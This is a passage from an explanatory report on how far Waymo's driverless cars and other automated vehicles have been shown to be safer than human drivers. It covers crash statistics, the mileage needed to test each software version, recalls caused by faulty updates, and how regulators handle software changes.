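Other companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Without the mileage, nobody outside a company can work out its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a rival that has since closed, but could not say whether that was many or few. Tesla publishes a method for counting collisions in cars whose human drivers supervise the software, according to *robotaxi safety crash data 2026* (2026) from Safe Self Drive, an anonymous website. Such figures cover the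 driver and the software working together, so they can't show how the software would do alone. A large share of the miles may also come from the easiest roads, where people are most willing to switch the software on.

### Deaths

Federal reports show at least two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars without a driver. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) records that the Waymo was stationary. NBC Bay Area called the crash the first fatal one involving a driverless car, because the Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a safety driver.

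The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to the copy of Waymo's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn right into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist came up behind and hit its rear left corner while it was moving at 8 miles per hour. He fell into the next lane, where a passing car struck him and drove off. He died in hospital.

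Neither report establishes who was at fault, but in both crashes the Waymo was stopped or nearly stopped. A statistical comparison requires an estimate of how many such crashes human drivers would have had. In the IIHS data, human drivers on the same cities' surface streets were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's figure of 1.09, mainly because the IIHS rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash instead of every person killed, and perhaps because city streets differ from the national road network.

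At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, and human drivers would have had a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. This suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers are, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% confidence standard. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. If Waymo's cars had been in a third fatal crash in the same period, the chance of human drivers doing as well would rise from 6% to 15%.

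Waymo does not report deaths separately, for much the same reason: it has not yet driven far enough for a significant result. That may change soon. The chance would fall to 5% if the fleet reached 286 million miles with only two fatal crashes, and it drives the remaining 15 million miles in about four weeks. But as with the extended tests discussed earlier, anyone who keeps checking until the figure looks good runs a risk of error higher than 5%. The number of fatal crashes could also rise. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a November 2026 crash in Phoenix in which a car travelling at speed hit a stationary Waymo. One person, reportedly the car's driver, went to hospital with life-threatening injuries.

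One could instead count only the deaths that Waymo's driving caused. If it caused neither of the two crashes, the count is zero, and the 3/n rule puts the rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark would then also have to include only the crashes that people caused. If people cause about half the fatal crashes they are in, they would be expected to cause three over this distance and would have a 5% chance of causing none. The evidence is therefore about equally strong whether or not the blameless crashes are counted.

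### Whether fewer injuries mean fewer deaths

Injury crashes are hundreds of times as common as deaths, so the case for Waymo's safety depends mainly on them. They are a good surrogate for deaths only if both fall by about the same proportion. In that case, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would lower the expected number of fatal crashes from six to about one, and its 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes would lower it to 0.3. At least two fatal crashes have occurred, which fits the estimate of one well enough but fits 0.3 rather poorly.

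There are reasons to expect deaths to fall by more than injuries. Waymo points out that its cars do not speed, drink or look at a phone, and that these are among the main causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software in the place of each human driver. In simulation it avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other one. (This evidence has the weaknesses of any simulation, and Waymo ran it.)

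The types of crash that remain also look less deadly. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at junctions, where vehicles hit each other from the side, while Waymo's cars had 15. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo's cars had 88. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human ones. Most involve another driver rear-ending a slow or stationary robotaxi, which in city traffic tends to cause neck injuries more often than deaths.

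But the same shift could also raise the proportion of serious crashes that are fatal. As a car causes fewer crashes, a larger share of those it still has will be other people's mistakes, and some of these are violent. Judging from Waymo's percentages, two of its three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so the two fatal crashes were probably among the three. For human drivers, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to estimate Waymo's death rate by multiplying its serious-injury rate by the human proportion of deaths.

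A deeper objection is that the failures that kill people may differ in kind from those that injure them. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes one fatal crash every 50 million miles and no other harm. The fault alone would cause fatal crashes nearly as often as human drivers are in them. Yet it would raise the rate of injury crashes only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and detecting that rise would take about 21 billion miles of driving on each software version. A company that tracked only injuries would miss the fault until it caused deaths, which at the present mileage would occur about once every three months.

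Deployed fleets have failed in unusual ways. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. Teoh and colleagues cite it as one of two crashes that led companies to shut down their programmes. Records of minor collisions or of injuries at junctions would not have shown what the car would do with a person underneath it. Other crashes have little to do with the driving policy. The 45 crashes covered by Understanding AI include one in which a Waymo's front wheel came off and three in which a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Two of those three were among the seven crashes that caused significant injuries.

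Surrogate outcomes therefore work best for familiar types of crash. Most deaths from human driving happen in such crashes, so a car that avoids most injuries in every common type very probably avoids many deaths as well. Only death counts, or tests that look directly for the fault, can show how many deaths the car adds in unfamiliar types of crash.

### What one version can show

Waymo (2026) says that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet ran a single software version, one week would be enough to test whether that version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Over 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about three. A version that had no more than eight would be better than human drivers with 95% confidence, and one as good as the present fleet would almost certainly pass.

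For serious-injury crashes, the 3/p formula gives 3/0.21, or about 14 million miles without one. The fleet drives that far in less than a month, and a software version with Waymo's present rate would have an 85% chance of passing.

It takes far more driving to find out whether a version is worse than the one before. If the two versions have crash rates λ₁ and λ₂, the distance each must drive is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

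with the same 95% confidence and 80% power as in RAND's formula, which make (z₁ + z₂)² equal to 6.19. Suppose the old version has Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new one is 20% worse, at 0.804. The sum of the rates is 1.474 and the square of their difference is 0.018, so n is about 508 million miles. That is nearly twice all the driving Waymo has ever done without a human, and each version needs it.

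| What the company wants to find out | Miles on each version | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Whether injury crashes are rarer than for human drivers | 4 million | 1 week |
| The same for serious injuries, with none allowed | 14 million | Under 4 weeks |
| Whether an update has doubled injury crashes | 28 million | 7 weeks |
| Whether an update has raised them by 50% | 92 million | 5 months |
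| Whether an update has raised them by 20% | 508 million | 2½ years |
| Whether an update has doubled serious-injury crashes | 1.7 billion | 8 years |
| Whether deaths are 20% rarer than for human drivers | 11 billion | Over 50 years |

The last row uses RAND's figure. The higher benchmark of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would still give about 27 years.

Waymo's injury crash rate in the table is so low that an update could double it, to 1.34 per million miles, and it would still be 64% below the rate for human drivers. A company that compared each version only with human drivers would approve the update, even though passengers would be safer with the old version.

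If the old version's record is long enough to make its rate practically certain, the wait is shorter, because the new version needs only about 250 million miles to reveal a 20% rise. A fleet ten times as large would also shorten the wait, driving the full 508 million miles in three months, but it would expose ten times as many people to a bad update during that time. Running both versions at once, on different cars in the same cities, does not reduce the mileage needed, but it keeps the effects of a wet winter or a move to new streets from being mistaken for effects of the software change.

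Counting minor collisions would give quicker answers because there are many more of them, but they are a weaker guide to the risk of death. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, neither vehicle changed speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Anyone comparing a version from before that date with a later one has to allow for this change, or use only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies must still report.

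### Totals that mix many versions

Waymo has changed its software, and some of its hardware, many times over its 271.3 million miles. Most of its published rates combine all the rider-only miles, so they don't describe any single version. The company says that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part, and that car-safety researchers commonly pool different products, as when they measure the effect of automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers.

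That defence is fair for Waymo's question, which is how its service has affected road safety so far. But a pooled rate is much weaker evidence about the version on the road today. If the latest version had driven 4 million miles and caused injury crashes at five times the usual rate, it would have added about 11 crashes to the total and raised the pooled rate only from 0.67 to 0.71. Waymo would notice the weekly count jump from about three to 13, but a reader of the published totals would see almost no change.

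The average is weighted towards recent software. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so its cars drove 37% of the total in the first half of 2026. Subtracting one data release from the next also gives a rough estimate for the latest quarter. The percentages imply a total of three serious crashes by the end of March and the same total by the end of June, so the fleet seems to have driven about 50 million miles in that quarter without one. Human drivers would have had about eight. Late police reports may add a crash, but on these figures alone the serious-injury rate for the quarter was at least about 60% below the benchmark, with 95% confidence. This estimate excludes the software of 2023, but it still combines three months of updates.

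Smaller changes over time are much harder to interpret. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, through October 2023. The pooled rate is now 0.67, but the increase does not establish that safety has worsened. The early figure comes from about three crashes, where the present rate would predict five, and the service has since spread to other streets and cities. In the IIHS data, police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there would be about a one in six chance of a difference that large even if nothing had changed.

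A long run of good results under changing software is evidence about the company as well as its cars. Waymo argues that the record builds confidence in its process for deciding whether a release is ready. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found reductions of 64% and 55%, close to their own 68%, and conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety as the technology developed. An assessor could reasonably treat this as evidence that the next update will do no great harm. But the studies could not have detected an update that made things 20% worse for a few weeks, and they contain almost no information about deaths.

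Outsiders can't do the calculation for a single software version. Federal crash reports do label the software. The report on the Tempe crash gives "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), on a San Francisco crash reported nine months later, gives Version 11. Since the version number rose by only one between these reports, each label may well cover many smaller updates. But Waymo publishes its mileage by place, not by label, so nobody else can divide Version 11's crashes by its miles. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. They do not ask for it by software version.

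## Software updates on the road and how they are approved

Even without mileage for each version, outsiders can sometimes find out what faults a particular version had. When a manufacturer in the United States decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA and fix it free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the fix is a software download. Some of these reports name the version that introduced the fault, so readers can use them to check whether a software change can cause a failure that the old software did not have.

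### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version of its driving software that stopped for these buses but sometimes set off again too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to two parts of the software. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August version changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a car waiting for a school bus was in its way, and the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August version.

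Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about this kind of failure in 2017. A change to prediction caused an old feature elsewhere in the software to do harm, and an engineer who read only the changed code might easily have missed the problem.

The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo detected the first known case, a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. In October, engineers found out why such cases had become more frequent. On 30 October, an internal committee decided to issue a fix before the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

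Waymo gives no mileage in the report, but its driverless cars averaged about 2.3 million miles a week in 2025. At that pace, the first known case came two or three million miles after broad deployment, and the fleet drove about 20 million miles before every car had the correction. That is far too little driving to show anything about deaths, but it revealed this fault because illegal passes are much more frequent than deaths and easy to recognise.

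Engineers might have found the fault sooner by replaying recorded drives. If the old version had waited for a stopped school bus in one of them, they could have checked whether the new version would set off. They would not have needed to predict how anyone would react, because setting off would have been both the first decision on which the two versions differed and the fault itself.

### False braking in Tesla's driver-assistance system

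Tesla caught a faulty update much faster in October 2021. The update affected a driver-assistance system, so a human driver was still responsible for the car and had to watch the road. Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent the new version to a group of customers who were testing features early. By the next morning, some had reported false collision warnings and needless emergency braking.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla responded within hours by cancelling the update on cars that hadn't installed it and, on others, switching off the warnings and automatic braking or restoring an earlier version. Its engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday. Tesla received 39 customer reports that might be related, from a group of 11,728 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

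The update had disrupted communication between two computer chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and sometimes produced negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger the brakes.

This case qualifies the 2017 paper's claim that engineers can test sensing on recordings. Running the same networks on stored video in a data centre would probably not have revealed the fault, because it arose from how the car's own chips woke up. Tesla's customers found it quickly because they were sitting in the cars when the brakes came on. A robotaxi company has no driver to report such a fault, so it must rely on its logs, its passengers and complaints from other people.

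### Faults with no known starting version

Other recalls concern faults that may have been in the software for years. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo reports 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo identifies the version that made such collisions much less likely, which it released on 7 November 2024, but does not identify a version that introduced the problem. The last collision happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the new version across the fleet, and Waymo does not say which version that car was running.

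Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, so they hit such a barrier about once every 3 million miles. If that rate is taken as known, about 9 million miles without hitting one would show with 95% confidence that the new version was better. The fleet could have driven that far in about a month.

Waymo's pause of freeway service in May 2026 also involved software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six times in April when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its operations' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other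 hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that the company was updating its software to handle construction zones and flooded roads better. Waymo installed the new software in all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June, and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Waymo does not identify an update that caused the freeway fault, and there may not have been one. The company had offered public freeway rides only since late 2025, so the fault may have gone unnoticed until its cars had driven through enough construction zones to reveal it.

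### When the correction is in doubt

A correction is also a software change, and it can fail or introduce a new fault. Waymo's correction to how its cars behave around school buses passed the company's validation in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo said every car had the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

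The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the correction. NHTSA is trying to establish whether these violations have a different cause from the earlier ones. Waymo says it has significantly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

The freeway problem came back too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the June software helped, because that depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many construction zones they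 met in each period.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy.

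These recalls show that updates can introduce new faults and that companies catch some of them within days or weeks. They can't show how often updates introduce faults, because that also depends on how many updates did no harm. They also leave out faults that companies find before release and faults that nobody has noticed. All the faults described here caused visible events, and most caused no collision. An update that very rarely caused a death, without causing lesser problems first, would give no such warning.

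### How Waymo approves a new version

In approval guidelines published in 2025, Waymo treats approval as a judgement about residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and correction. It does not try to prove a death rate for every version. Its reviewers assess each release candidate, a version proposed for release, against criteria that include how well the car avoids collisions, how many crashes Waymo predicts and how severe they would be, whether the car obeys traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and how secure the software is against attack.

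Waymo tests its software in a library of urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising. It compares the software's response with that of a simulated driver who is sober and always attentive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company used these tests when it began driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. Engineers can rerun the tests for every proposed software update, in simulation or on a test track, without driving more miles on public roads.

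To predict crashes, Waymo combines simulation with road driving in which a trained person sits at the wheel. If that person takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done had it kept driving itself. They can then estimate the chance of injury from the speed and angle of any simulated impact. A near miss can therefore help engineers estimate the risk of serious crashes, but only if the simulated road users behave realistically.

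Waymo installs approved versions gradually. Its August 2025 version took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, while the November correction took 12 days. Gradual installation exposes fewer people to a bad update, but the first few cars may not drive far enough to reveal the fault. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations in about 20 million miles, so a first stage of a million miles would have had a 55% chance of producing none. The chance of seeing an illegal pass would have been higher, because not every pass led to a citation. Waymo had also presumably done much of its testing that summer, when few school buses run.

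Monitoring after release is part of the approval process. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it shows whether the cars meet the measures on which the company based its approval. In the school-bus case, Waymo found the fault through monitoring, but only after the version had passed approval and reached most of the fleet.

Waymo's wider safety case, described in 2023, divides hazards into those that arise from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. An update to the planner mainly affects the evidence about driving behaviour, so Waymo can keep using much of its other evidence, such as that about brakes or how staff respond to a stranded car. The safety case also allows confidence to grow with experience on the road, but Waymo does not quantify how much the results of earlier versions count.

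### What the rules require after a change

Most current rules require someone to assess what a software change might affect, but few say how much new test driving the change requires. The table covers two technical standards, the laws of the United States, California and the United Kingdom, and the UN's vehicle regulations, which apply in Europe and many countries elsewhere.

| Rule | What a software change triggers | New driving required |
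|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | The manufacturer assesses the effects. If the update affects an approved system, the approval authority must extend the approval or grant a new one. | No fixed amount |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The authority may require further tests before it extends the approval. | No fixed amount |
| UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products | The developer analyses the change and updates the safety case. | No fixed amount |
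| ISO 26262, if a company relies on past use | The company must show that the change does not undermine the past record. | Up to 1.2 billion hours in total, without an incident |
| US federal law | Nothing in advance. The company must recall the software if it proves defective. | None |
| California's permits | The company needs approval to drive in new conditions, but not for an ordinary update. | No fixed amount per update |
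| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle must still meet the conditions of its authorisation. | None set in the Act |

Regulation 156 mainly covers how a manufacturer manages its updates. The manufacturer must track which software each vehicle has and be able to identify the vehicles an update is meant for. It must also record whether the update affects safety or anything an authority has approved. An authority audits this process and certifies it for up to three years. If an update fails during installation, the vehicle must return to its previous software or be left in a safe state. These rules should prevent a botched installation, but they would not detect a correctly installed version that drives badly.

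Regulation 157 and a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles set requirements for the driving itself. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties that baseline to the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. It also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about a third of RAND's rate for human drivers at 30 miles per hour. By the 3/p formula, proving this by driving would take 30 million hours without a death. Instead of requiring this, the regulation has authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle.

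ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, is the only one of these rules with a figure close to Mobileye's. A company that wants to rely on a component's past use, instead of showing that it followed the standard's development process, must show a low enough rate of incidents that could have been dangerous. For the most critical components, the limit is one per billion hours at 70% confidence. By the failure-free formula, that takes 1.2 billion hours without such an incident (−ln 0.3 is about 1.2). Software that changes every few weeks could hardly qualify unless the company could carry its record over from one version to the next. Companies can avoid this by following the development process and repeating the parts that a change affects. But the standard covers malfunctions, not bad decisions by a planner that is working as its programmers intended.

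UL 4600 covers the driving policy. It requires the developer to write a safety case, have someone independent of the design team assess it, and watch for signs after release that an assumption was wrong. It sets no pass mark for crash rates and does not prescribe road tests. When the prediction software changes, a developer who follows the standard properly should recheck every claim that depends on it, perhaps including the claim that the car waits for school buses. To do this, an engineer must first notice which claims depend on prediction.

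Under American federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve software before its release. Companies usually update the software before filing a recall, as Waymo did with one of the recalls it filed on 19 November 2026. After a collision involving an officer directing traffic by hand, Waymo updated how its cars respond to such directions, and it completed the update on 6 November. This arrangement lets companies correct a dangerous fault quickly, but it also means NHTSA usually examines a correction only after it is on the road.

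California can intervene earlier because companies need its permission to operate. The DMV imposed the freeway ban because incidents recurred despite corrective action taken after earlier ones in May. According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026), Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The published requirement does not specify how much evidence will be enough. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained people at the wheel. The company can therefore collect some of that evidence without passengers.

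The British law requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average human driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and left most of the rules on software changes to later regulations.

### Whether the developer's judgement is enough

Critics object that most of these processes leave the main decisions to the company that wants to release the software. Koopman, the lead author of UL 4600, has long argued for independent checks. A developer usually chooses the tests, decides which results are acceptable and judges whether an update is minor. In the school-bus case, Waymo's own committees decided when to issue the correction and whether to call it a recall. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally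 before deciding on the recall. The comparison is reasonable, but Waymo had an interest in the result.

A safety case does not remove this problem, because a company can overlook a fault and still write a persuasive argument. An outside assessor may notice the omission, but usually sees only the evidence the company provides.

The usual objection to making a company restart its test driving after each change is that this would prevent it from repairing faults. Even at Waymo's current pace, driving RAND's minimum of 275 million miles would take 69 weeks. If that rule had applied to the school-bus correction, Waymo would have had to spend 16 months either using software it knew was faulty or keeping its cars off the road. It would also have needed other cars to drive the corrected version for all those miles, probably in public traffic. A company facing such a rule might leave small faults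 alone, since repairing them would require as much testing as a new planner.

That reply is a good argument against full retesting, but it does not justify leaving everything to the developer. A regulator could ask for evidence about the particular fault. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus less than once in 1,000 encounters, a company would need 3,000 encounters without a violation. It could stage many of them on a test track with a real bus, varying the road layout and what the children do. The company could release an urgent fix first and limit where the cars drive until it has the results.

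California's freeway ban works roughly this way. Waymo can keep running its cars on city streets and correcting other faults while it gathers evidence about freeways. But the ban came only after repeated incidents, and a test aimed at a known fault is unlikely to find a new one elsewhere. The August 2025 update was meant to change how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it might well have passed a test of prediction while still making the cars drive past school buses.
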